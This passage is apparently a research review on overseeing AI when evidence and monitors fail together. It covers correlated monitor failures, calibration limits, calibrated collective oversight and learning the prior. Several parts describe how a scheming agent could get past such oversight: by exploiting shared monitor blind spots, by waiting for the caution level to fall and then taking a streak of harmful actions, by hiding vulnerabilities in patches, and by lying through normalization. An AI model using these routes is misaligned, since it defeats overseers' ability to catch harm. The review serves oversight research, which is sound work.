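Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is scheming, and each paper reports a test that an honest AI passes 80% of the time. If the theory behind the tests is right, a scheming AI passes 40% of the time. If the theory is wrong, a scheming AI passes 80% of the time, the same as an honest one. The overseer gives the theory a 10% chance of being wrong.

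A scheming AI then passes any single test with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 44%. If the overseer treats the tests as independent, the probability of ten passes is 0.44¹⁰ for a scheming AI and 0.8¹⁰ for an honest one, so the chance of scheming after ten passes is 0.25%. But the theory is either right for all ten tests or wrong for all ten. A scheming AI therefore passes every test with probability 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, and the chance of scheming is 9.2%. More tests based on the same theory could never bring it below 9.1%. Counting the ten tests as one would be the opposite error, because it would ignore most of the evidence and leave the chance at 35%.

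Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of correlated uncertainty:

- The agents share weights, training data and training methods.
- The people who review the work share biases.
- The studies share assumptions, methods and concepts.

Human research has some of these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in automated research, because the agents are often copies of one model and can produce more papers than anyone can check for hidden connections. The correlations can also change suddenly. For instance, if a new AI learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

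Monitors' failures can be dependent as a group even if no two monitors' failures are correlated. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of bad actions and each pair misses 1% together, as independence predicts. If the third monitor fails whenever the other two do, all three miss 1% together, which is ten times the rate independence predicts. An overseer who checks only pairs would not detect this dependence.

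Bowkis and colleagues argue from theory and don't measure how often such errors occur in safety research. The experiments on shared mistakes make the argument's premise plausible, but they used exam questions and programming problems, not judgements about whether an AI is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events, which would show whether the agents can combine correlated evidence correctly.

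### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

Developers often organise their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "this system is safe to deploy" into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out a method for building such arguments and assessing confidence in them. If the main claim follows only when all the smaller ones are true, there are two simple ways to combine their probabilities:

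- Product: multiply them, which assumes independence.
- Sum of doubts: add up the chances that each is false and subtract the total from 1.

If 20 claims each have a 99% chance of being true and their failures are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. However the failures depend on each other, the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, 20%, so the chance that all are true is at least 80%.

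The two figures are close because dependence does little harm when every claim has to be true. If the claims share their doubts completely, so that they are all true or all false together, the confidence is higher, at 99%. When any one of several safeguards is enough, a shared cause has the opposite effect:

| Argument | Errors independent | Errors always together | Errors never together |
|---|---|---|---|
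| All 20 claims must be true, each 99% likely | 82% | 99% | 80% |
| One of three monitors must catch a bad action, each 90% likely to | 99.9% | 90% | 100% |

The sum of doubts quickly becomes uninformative. With 100 claims, each held with 99% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in the whole argument is zero. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Using illustrative probabilities for the claim's seven components, multiplying them gave a confidence of 20%, and summing the doubts gave zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%, which they think would be extremely hard to achieve.

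Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it. They do identify realistic common causes of failure. The same team and budget may cover detecting attacks, revising the safety case and shutting the system down, so a staff shortage could delay all three.

Adding a claim to a safety case can only lower the calculated confidence, so a more thorough case can look worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but this brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was meant to limit. A low result also doesn't show that the system is dangerous, because a system can be safe even if a claim in its safety case is false.

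### What can an overseer do about shared failures?

The programming experiments suggest that building monitors on different models helps reduce shared failures, but models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two. Voting can also do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98%, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

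A better approach is to choose monitors by how rarely they fail together. In a test with 1,000 known bad actions, two independent monitors that each miss 10% would both miss about 10 actions, while two with the shared cause described earlier would both miss about 27. With three monitors, all would miss about one action if they were independent and about 20 if they had the shared cause. The result applies only to the kinds of bad action in the test, so an attack of another kind could still get past every monitor.

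Overseers can also model the common causes they know about, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks to do so. In the monitor example, the network would have a variable for whether the file format is readable, and each monitor would have one miss rate for readable files and another for unreadable ones. Adding a single cause raises the treewidth by at most one, so it adds little computation. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers go further by searching for common failure modes and redesigning systems to remove them.

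But a model can include only the causes that someone has thought of. The overseer can add a beta factor for unknown causes, but its value is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. For the three monitors, raising the beta factor from 1% to 20% increases the joint miss rate from 0.2% to 2%.

Relying on fewer, more decisive pieces of evidence leaves fewer dependencies to consider. If one experiment could settle whether an AI was scheming, there would be no other evidence to combine it with. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overseer who asks an agent to select the few most important papers still has to trust its selection. They propose instead that agents produce a small set of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. The developer would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could check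 the smaller set more easily, but a high score would not show that the original conclusions were right, since the new studies could reproduce an error that all the original papers share.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 cases. If they are independent, both fail once in 100 million cases, but if 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause (a beta factor of 1%), both fail about once in a million. A million tests would show no joint failure 99% of the time if the safeguards were independent and 36% of the time if they had the shared cause, so seeing none would be only weak evidence that the risk wasn't a hundred times higher than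 independence implies.

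## How much data does it take to calibrate many probabilities?

An overseer who can't list every shared cause of failure could instead compare forecasts with what happened and correct any that turn out wrong. A few thousand cases are often enough to do this for a single yes-or-no outcome. Checking the joint distribution of ten outcomes can take more cases than anyone could collect, so the overseer has to check a weaker property.

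### One yes-or-no outcome

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The overseer groups cases by forecast, finds the gap in each group between the forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ P(f = v) · |E[y | f = v] − v|, summed over every forecast value v.

Suppose a monitor gives 9,000 actions a 1% chance of being harmful and another 1,000 actions a 20% chance. If 90 of the 9,000 and 300 of the 1,000 turn out to be harmful, the gaps between the predicted and actual rates are zero and ten percentage points, and the ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. Collina and colleagues show that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, someone who acts on forecasts with an ECE of ε does at most 2ε worse on average than under any other rule based on the forecasts alone.

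Many monitors give scores such as 0.0137 that hardly ever recur, so the overseer has to group similar scores into bins. Narrow bins exaggerate the error. If a perfectly calibrated monitor gives every action a slightly different score near 10%, and each bin holds one action, the gap between score and outcome is about 0.1 for harmless actions and 0.9 for harmful ones. The measured ECE is then about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Even with 100 actions per bin, chance alone produces an apparent ECE of about 0.024.

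Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a monitor forecasts a 5% risk for actions whose true risk is 15%, and a 15% risk for equally common actions whose true risk is 5%. Every forecast is off by ten percentage points, but in a bin from 0 to 20% the errors cancel, so the measured ECE is zero.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias from binning becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to use the cube root of the number of cases, which would mean about 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 100 for a million. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) calculates a limit on the number of bins for forecasts of continuous quantities, such as how long a task will take. In an example with 5,000 cases and a forecasting error that swings back and forth 50 times across the range, an overseer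 can use up to 303 bins while the chances of a false alarm and a miss add up to no more than 10%.

ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the forecasts. If half of all actions are harmful and a monitor gives each action a 50% probability of being harmful, the ECE is zero. If the monitor instead gives 49.9% to the harmful actions and 50.1% to the harmless ones, the ECE is about 0.5. Researchers therefore also use the distance from calibration, which is how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In this example, that distance is 0.1 percentage points.

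*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that computing the exact distance from a forecaster to the nearest perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even for one yes-or-no outcome whose distribution is fully known. A perfectly calibrated forecaster in effect sorts the possible inputs into groups and gives each group its average rate of harm. Finding the nearest one means searching over ways to sort the inputs, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For any fixed error ε, Qiao's algorithm approximates the distance in polynomial time, but the exponent of the polynomial grows in proportion to 1/ε.

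Qiao shows that about 1/ε³ cases are enough to estimate the distance without overstating it by more than ε. An estimate that also avoids understating it by more than ε needs at least about √N/ε cases, where N is the number of possible inputs. A modest test can therefore show that a monitor is badly calibrated, but not that it is well calibrated.

The smooth calibration error is easier to estimate. It replaces separate bins with weights that change gradually with the forecast, and about 1/ε² cases are enough to estimate it to within ε. But it only loosely bounds the distance from calibration. Under the inequalities that Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, a smooth calibration error of 0.01 is compatible with a distance anywhere from 0.005 to 0.57.

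### Ten outcomes at once

A joint forecast for ten pass-or-fail checkpoints assigns a probability to each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of results. Exactly one combination occurs in each run, so this is multi-class prediction with k = 1,024 classes. The strictest standard, canonical calibration, requires that among runs given the same full list of k probabilities, each class occurs at a rate equal to its listed probability.

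Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that checking this standard can take a number of cases exponential in k. For large enough k, any method that reliably distinguishes perfectly calibrated forecasts from forecasts at a distance of at least α needs at least

(c/α)^((k−1)/2)

cases, where c is a constant. The proof compares two worlds with the same forecasts:

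- In the honest world, each run's outcome is a fresh draw from the listed probabilities.
- In the rigged world, the outcome is a random draw only when a list first appears. Every later run with that list has the same outcome.

The forecasts in the rigged world are badly wrong, because each list leads to one fixed outcome. But nobody can tell the worlds apart until some list has appeared twice. If N lists are equally common, a repeat takes about √N runs, for the same reason that 23 people have an even chance of including two with the same birthday. The number of clearly different lists grows exponentially with k.

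These figures for the checkpoints follow from the theorem but do not appear in the paper. With k = 1,024, the exponent is 511.5, so if the tolerance α is half of c, the overseer needs at least 2^511.5 runs, or about 10¹⁵⁴. With 40 checkpoints, the exponent is about 550 billion.

An overseer who assumes the ten checkpoints are independent needs to state only ten probabilities instead of 1,023. If each is a multiple of 10%, there are still 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible lists of probabilities. If all the lists were equally common, probably none would recur in the first 100,000 runs. A monitor that uses only 20 different lists is far easier to check, because each list recurs often, but it can't distinguish more than 20 kinds of run.

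The cheap alternative is to calibrate the probability of each class separately, which Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum consider too weak. They give the example of an image classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, although their sum is a badly calibrated probability for "cat or dog". The same can happen in oversight. Suppose the first thing to go wrong in a run is a data leak, a deleted file or nothing, and four kinds of run are equally common:

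| Forecast: leak | Forecast: deletion | Actual: leak | Actual: deletion | Forecast: either | Actual: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Leaks occur in 20% of the runs with a 20% leak forecast and in 40% of those with a 40% forecast, and the same is true of deletions. But the forecast probability that something will go wrong is off by 20 percentage points in every row.

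Producing calibrated forecasts is easier than checking whether someone else's are calibrated. For example, an overseer who always reports the long-run frequencies of the 1,024 combinations is calibrated. The task is harder if the overseer must forecast one run at a time while an adversary picks the outcomes. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives the first method for this setting that needs only polynomially many rounds in k for any fixed accuracy ε. It also proves that no method can keep the number of rounds polynomial in both k and 1/ε.

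Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number of rounds to k^O(1/ε) for k outcomes. For d separate yes-or-no probabilities, their method takes d^O(1/ε) rounds, but it calibrates only the marginal probabilities. If the exponent were exactly 1/ε and ε were 0.1, ten separate probabilities would take 10¹⁰ rounds, and their 1,024 combinations would take about 10³⁰. In both versions, the forecasts are built from weighted averages of past outcomes and use no other information about the run in progress.

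### Weaker guarantees that cost less

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose a compromise called projected smooth calibration. It requires that, for every subset of the k classes, the total probability the forecaster gives the subset is close to some perfectly calibrated yes-or-no forecast. "At least three checkpoints fail" and "checkpoints 3 and 7 both fail" each describe a subset of the 1,024 combinations, so the guarantee covers the joint questions an overseer would ask. However, the calibrated forecasts for different subsets may not all come from one joint distribution.

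Checking this property to accuracy α takes k^O(1/α) cases, where k is the number of classes, and about as much computing time. For a fixed α, that is polynomial in k, but each extra checkpoint doubles k. If the exponent were exactly 1/α, ten checkpoints would take about a million cases at α = 0.5 and about 10³⁰ at α = 0.1. Under standard assumptions, no method is polynomial in both k and 1/α.

An overseer can save much more data by calibrating only for the decisions they will make. Suppose the overseer can allow an action, ask a person to check it, or block it. Decision calibration requires the forecasts to be right on average among the cases that lead to each choice. Collina and colleagues treat this as one test per choice, and the data needed to pass a set of tests grows as log(number of tests)/ε². For three choices and ε = 0.01, that is about 11,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. Passing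 these tests guarantees that the overseer could not have gained much, on average, by changing every "allow" to "block" or making any other such switch.

If the payoff depends only on whether harm occurs, the overseer needs to forecast only that outcome. The overseer doesn't have to model dependence between the checkpoints, because the frequency of harm after each choice already reflects it. This saving depends on knowing the choices and payoffs in advance. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that correcting forecasts for every possible decision-maker takes only a polynomial amount of data but is probably computationally intractable, even with only two choices.

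An average over all allowed actions can also hide a rare type of action that is usually harmful. To avoid this, the overseer can require calibration within many overlapping groups, such as actions that touch passwords or actions taken late at night. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that this raises the data needed from about 1/ε² cases to about 1/ε³, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.01, that is about a million cases instead of 10,000. For k classes, Collina and colleagues put the requirement at about 1/ε^(k+1) cases, which makes it infeasible to calibrate a joint forecast within each group for even a few checkpoints.

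### How well calibrated are AI monitors?

Recent measurements suggest that many AI monitors are not well calibrated even for one yes-or-no outcome. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The best calibrated, LLaDA-Guard, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875, which is a gap of almost nine percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard also made many more errors with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard. When the average gap is this large, an overseer can't take a score of 1% to mean that the risk is 1%.

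AI agents are often overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that reviewed finished tasks predicted success 77% of the time, but only 22% of the tasks had succeeded. Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration, but some overconfidence remained. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three methods it used to elicit confidence from agents. The scores were still useful for ranking attempts, because successful ones tended to score higher.

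Overseers can correct a consistent bias by replacing each score with the frequency observed among past cases with similar scores. Collina and colleagues explain that this recalibration doesn't increase a forecaster's squared error. But a correction learned from ordinary tasks may not hold for deliberate attacks, and recalibration also leaves the joint distribution unknown.

### Controlling an error rate directly

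Some methods, such as conformal prediction, limit how often errors occur without estimating the probability of each one. Suppose an overseer has a monitor's scores for 99 unsafe runs and sets the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If a new unsafe run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold with probability 5%. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable.

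*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that a single calibrated threshold was a simple and effective way to monitor language models. But if safe and unsafe runs get similar scores, a threshold that catches 95% of the unsafe runs will also stop most of the safe ones.

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the requirement that new cases resemble old ones. It adjusts the level of caution after each outcome. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use it to combine several weak AI overseers into a system they call Calibrated Collective Oversight:

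1. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer scores every action. An action's penalty Δ is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between their scores for that action and for the fallback.
3. The system chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ is the current level of caution.
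4. After the action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α). The target loss rate is α, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose an action has utility 0.9 and penalty 1.2, and the fallback has utility 0.3. The system takes the action while λ is below 0.5 and otherwise uses the fallback. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions at one in 20.

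Let λ̄ be a level of caution at which the system always chooses the fallback, and λ₀ the starting level. After T actions,

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T.

The proof adds up the adjustments to λ, which total η times the excess of losses over the target. λ can't rise much above λ̄ because the fallback causes no loss, so the excess is limited. With λ̄ = 1 and λ₀ = 0, the bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses.

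Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions by usefulness, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The loss was the number of ethical violations above the minimum possible at that step. In ten runs of 100 steps in one game, the averages were:

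| Rule | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates were close to the targets, and meeting the loosest target did not reduce the reward. But the fallback in each situation was the action that had the fewest violations according to further calls to Sonnet 4.5. A real overseer may not have such a reliable fallback.

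Hitting the target also doesn't show that the overseers can recognise harm. In a second experiment, a coding agent offered three patches for each of 300 software issues. In about half of the issues, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. With a 5% target, 5.0% of the chosen patches were vulnerable and 14.3% solved the issue. Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12.0% of issues with no vulnerabilities, while always choosing the thorough one solved 29.0% but introduced vulnerabilities in 55.0%. From these figures, choosing the thorough patch at random one time in 11, and the minimal one otherwise, would give 5% vulnerable patches and solve about 13.5% of issues, so the overseers' judgement added less than one percentage point to the share of issues solved.

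The guarantee doesn't require the overseers' errors to be independent, but it can fail if they all miss the same harm. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the fallback, the action's penalty is zero, and no value of λ will stop the system from choosing it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every action other than the fallback has a penalty above zero.

The guarantee also covers only the average. In the example with α = 5% and η = 0.1, 10,000 harmless actions would lower λ from 0 to −50. An agent that waited for this could then take more than 500 harmful actions in a row before λ reached 1, and the overall rate of harmful actions would still be about 5%. Keeping λ from falling below zero, as Overman and Bayati did in the coding experiment, would limit the streak to 11.

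The system also needs reports of whether each action caused harm. Random errors in these reports average out, and a limited delay matters less over time. But if the reports miss half of all harm, the true rate of harm can settle at twice the target. Feedback comes too late for a catastrophe, because λ rises only after the first one has happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for them.

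### Cases on which a trusted system must abstain

Even unlimited data would not let a calibrated system answer every question. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that predict whether a program will eventually halt. The system can answer "halts", answer "does not halt", or abstain, and it may choose among these at random. They call it calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's true chance of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They prove that for every calibrated system that always finishes its calculation, some program halts with probability at least 99%, yet the system always abstains on it. Anyone who assumes that the system is calibrated can prove that this program halts.

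The simplest case is a system that never gives a wrong answer. A program can run this system on the program's own code, loop forever if the answer is "halts", and halt otherwise. "Halts" would be a wrong answer, so the system can't give it, and the program halts. Anyone who assumes the system is never wrong can work this out, but the system can't give the correct answer. For a calibrated system, the program runs the system many times to estimate how often it gives each answer.

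This matters little for most monitoring. The theorem requires calibration on every program, but ordinary calibration is averaged over many cases, so a monitor can be wrong about this program and still be calibrated in the ordinary sense. The program also has to run the monitor on itself. An agent with access to the monitor's model could write such a program, and Panigrahy and Sharan consider self-referential calls plausible for general-purpose systems. But an overseer can refuse to run any program on which the monitor abstains, though this also blocks some harmless programs.

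Overseers can also ask whether a program will stop within a fixed number of steps. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit here for systems that never give a wrong answer. The limit applies only if the system has less computing time than the program. A monitor with more time can run the program in isolation and see whether it stops.

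## Can people judge the parts and recover the probability of the whole?

An overseer with too few recorded outcomes to calibrate a joint forecast can ask people for their judgement instead. People can often say how plausible a statement is, or whether it makes another more likely, but nobody can assess thousands of statements at once. The overseer therefore needs a way to work out the joint probability of many statements from judgements about a few at a time.

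### Learning the prior

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed learning the prior, a scheme that needs such a probability. It addresses the problem that a neural network can fit its training examples and still learn the wrong rule. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* gives the example of a network that learns to identify dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The rule "many white pixels in the lower half mean a husky" fits these photographs as well as a description of a fluffy, wolf-like dog does, but it fails when a husky stands on grass. People would find the description far more plausible even before seeing any photographs.

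The scheme uses this human judgement to choose between rules:

1. Write down a body of background statements, Z, such as a guide to dog breeds.
2. Ask people how plausible Z is in itself. Their answer is Prior(Z).
3. For each training photograph x with label y, ask people how likely that label would be if Z were true. Their answer is P(y | x, Z).
4. Search for the Z that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over the training photographs.
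5. Give the best Z to people, let them label new photographs with its help, and train a network to imitate them.

The search covers far more versions of Z than people could score, so other networks learn to imitate people's answers in steps 2 and 3. If people consider the wolf-like description a million times more plausible than the white-pixel rule, the search can select the rule only if the rule raises the sum in step 4 by more than ln(1,000,000), or about 14.

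People could judge Z directly if it were a few pages of text, but to match an ordinary network it has to contain everything useful the network would have learned from the data, which could fill a library. Someone labelling a photograph needs only the relevant passages, whereas Prior(Z) depends on all of Z.

If Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true, it depends heavily on how the statements are related. A thousand independent statements that are each 99% likely are all true with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, but if they are different wordings of one fact, that probability is 99%. The search only compares versions of Z, so a small probability is not a problem in itself, and Barnes suggests asking people which of two versions is more likely instead of asking for absolute probabilities. But wrongly assuming independence would lower the natural log of a repetitive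 guide's prior by about 10, as much as the guide would gain by raising the probability of the right label from 37% to 100% on ten photographs. An overseer who made this mistake could therefore reject a good guide merely for repeating itself.

The same difficulty arises when comparing two versions of Z. If they share 999 statements and differ in one, their relative probability depends on how likely each differing statement is, given the other 999.

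### Huskies and tomatoes

Irving, Shah and Hubinger (2022) ask in *Learning the Smooth Prior* whether judgements about small groups could be enough. Most of the text is notes by Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, with replies from Rohin Shah and comments by Evan Hubinger.

Irving considers four statements that describe huskies as wolf-like dogs in slightly different words, and a fifth that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each is 90% likely. The four husky statements are nearly equivalent, so the probability that all four are true is about 90%. Adding the tomato statement lowers this to 0.9², or 81%. Multiplying all five probabilities would give 59%.

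An overseer could avoid this error by sorting statements into groups and multiplying probabilities only across groups, if the groups had clear boundaries. But neural networks represent statements as points in a continuous space, and Irving expects that one could move from a statement about huskies to one about tomatoes in many small steps. Each statement would be almost equivalent to the next, but the first and last would be independent, so any boundary between groups would separate two statements that mean nearly the same thing.

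The example also counts against the hope that dependence is sparse, meaning that each statement is independent of all the others given a few neighbours. Irving rejects this because one can write down extremely large sets of highly dependent statements. A large dependent set can still be sparse, since all 40 checkpoints in a chain can be dependent even though each is independent of the rest given the two beside it. But a statement about huskies is related to statements about many topics, including wolves, fur, size and breeding, so fixing two of them doesn't make it independent of the rest. Paraphrases can also share an underlying fact that none of them states exactly. If the model leaves this fact out, it has to link every pair of paraphrases, just as it would have to link every pair of checkpoints if it left out a hidden fault that affects them all.

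### The n-way assumption

Irving therefore proposes a looser condition, the n-way assumption, under which the probability of Z can be computed from the probabilities of groups of at most n statements. Irving describes the idea as vague and doesn't explain in the notes how to do the computation.

Some distributions do satisfy the assumption with n = 2. Irving's example is the Gaussian process, a standard model for quantities that vary together, such as temperatures in different towns. Its averages, variances and pairwise correlations determine everything else. A chain of 40 checkpoints also satisfies it, because

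P(x₁, …, x₄₀) = [P(x₁, x₂) · P(x₂, x₃) · … · P(x₃₉, x₄₀)] / [P(x₂) · P(x₃) · … · P(x₃₉)].

More generally, if the overseer knows the dependence graph and its treewidth is w, groups of w + 1 outcomes are enough.

Without such knowledge, the assumption can fail with only three statements. Roll a fair four-sided die, and let A be the event that it shows 1 or 2 and B the event that it shows 1 or 3. Now consider two possible definitions of a third event, C:

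| Probability | C is "2 or 3" | C is "1 or 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Each event alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each pair together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three together | 0 | 1/4 |

The probability of each event and of each pair of events is the same in both columns, so we can't determine from these probabilities whether all three events ever happen together.

Larger groups don't remove the problem. Suppose someone rigs 40 coins so that the number of heads is always even, but otherwise leaves them random. Any 39 of the coins behave exactly like independent fair coins, and the same is true if the number of heads is always odd. An overseer who knew the exact probabilities for every group of up to 39 coins couldn't tell whether the chance of an even number of heads was 0% or 100%.

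The principle of maximum entropy is a common way to choose among the distributions that fit. It selects the one with the largest value of −Σ p log p, which spreads probability as evenly as the judgements allow. For the die, this gives each of the eight combinations of A, B and C a probability of 1/8, so the probability that all three events happen is 1/8. The true answer is 0 or 1/4, so the estimate is off by 12.5 percentage points either way. For the chain of checkpoints, maximum entropy recovers the exact joint distribution from the neighbouring pairs. The principle therefore works when there is no extra dependence among larger groups, but we can't tell from judgements about small groups whether that is so.

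Maximum entropy is also hard to compute. When people judge single statements and pairs, the maximum-entropy distribution usually has the form P(x) = e^(W(x))/K. W(x) is the sum of the weights of all statements that are true in the combination x and all pairs whose statements are both true in it. The normalising constant K is the sum of e^(W(x)) over all combinations, so for 1,000 statements it has 2^1000 terms.

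### When no joint distribution fits

A person's probability judgements can also contradict one another. Suppose someone gives each of three claims a 50% chance of being true and each pair a 5% chance of both being true. The judgements about any two claims are consistent, because they imply a 95% chance that at least one of the two is true. But together, the judgements imply that the chance of at least one of the three being true is at least 3 × 50% − 3 × 5% = 135%.

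Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any joint distribution fits a set of judgements. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) credits the problem to George Boole and explains that a set of judgements passes this test exactly when nobody can make a sure profit by betting against it.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that the problem is NP-complete even if each judgement concerns at most two statements. They translated the problem of colouring a graph with three colours, so that no two linked points match, into a set of judgements:

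- Each point is red with probability 1/3, green with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 1/3.
- No point has two colours, with probability 1.
- No two linked points have the same colour, with probability 1.

If the graph has a valid colouring, rotating the colours gives two more, and choosing one of the three at random satisfies every judgement. In the other direction, if some distribution satisfies every judgement, then every combination with positive probability is a valid colouring. A person could understand each judgement at a glance, but nobody knows a fast method that can check every such set of judgements for consistency.

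If m judgements are consistent, they fit some distribution that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 combinations. For 40 checkpoints with a judgement about each one and each pair, that is at most 821 of the trillion combinations, so an overseer could quickly verify such a distribution if someone supplied it. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for cases where each judgement concerns at most two statements and the links between statements form a tree.

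Judgements that involve products of probabilities, such as "these two failures are independent", appear to be harder still. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) reports that checking constraints of this general kind is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

### Does an approximate assumption suffice?

Shah suggested that two AIs could argue about Prior(Z) in front of a person. One might claim that it is 10^−30, because the first half of Z has probability 10^−13 and the second half, given the first, has probability 10^−17. The other might reply that the second half's probability, given the first, is 10^−11. They would keep splitting the disputed part until they disagreed about only one sentence, and the person would settle that disagreement.

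Irving objected that a person who judges only one or two statements at the end can recover the probability of the whole only if judging pairs of statements is enough to determine it. Shah replied that the last question is how likely one sentence is given all the others, so the AIs would have to keep arguing and could quote from the rest of Z. Irving answered that neither knew what such an argument would look like, which was some evidence that a workable procedure might not exist.

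Shah expected that if the n-way assumption is only approximately true, a sufficiently capable AI would eventually find misleading arguments that exploit the inaccuracy, and he suggested increasing n as AIs improve. Irving replied that the inaccuracy need not matter more as the AI becomes more capable. For example, computers round numbers, but in some calculations the resulting error has a proven limit that no choice of inputs can exceed. An overseer could allow a safety margin larger than the limit.

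That reply depends on having such a limit, and the rigged coins show that none exists for arbitrary dependence, since even groups of 39 leave a probability completely undetermined. Irving's hope therefore requires some restriction on the kinds of dependence that can occur. Irving agrees that one would have to understand how the assumption fails before choosing a margin.

Irving describes one such failure as lying "via normalization". Suppose an incident has 100 possible explanations, exactly one of which is true, and an AI gives a 10% probability to any explanation that a person asks about. If the person asks about five, the probabilities add up to a reasonable 50%, but for all 100 they would add up to 1,000%. An overseer could catch this by asking about 20 explanations chosen at random and multiplying the average answer by 100 to estimate the total. Irving thinks a working version of learning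 the prior would include such a check, which a conversation about a few explanations lacks.

A second example comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic (responds strongly to prices), and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. The probabilities that the two policies make sense then can't add up to more than 100%. An AI that gave 70% to each in separate conversations would be incoherent, but someone who saw only one of the conversations couldn't tell.

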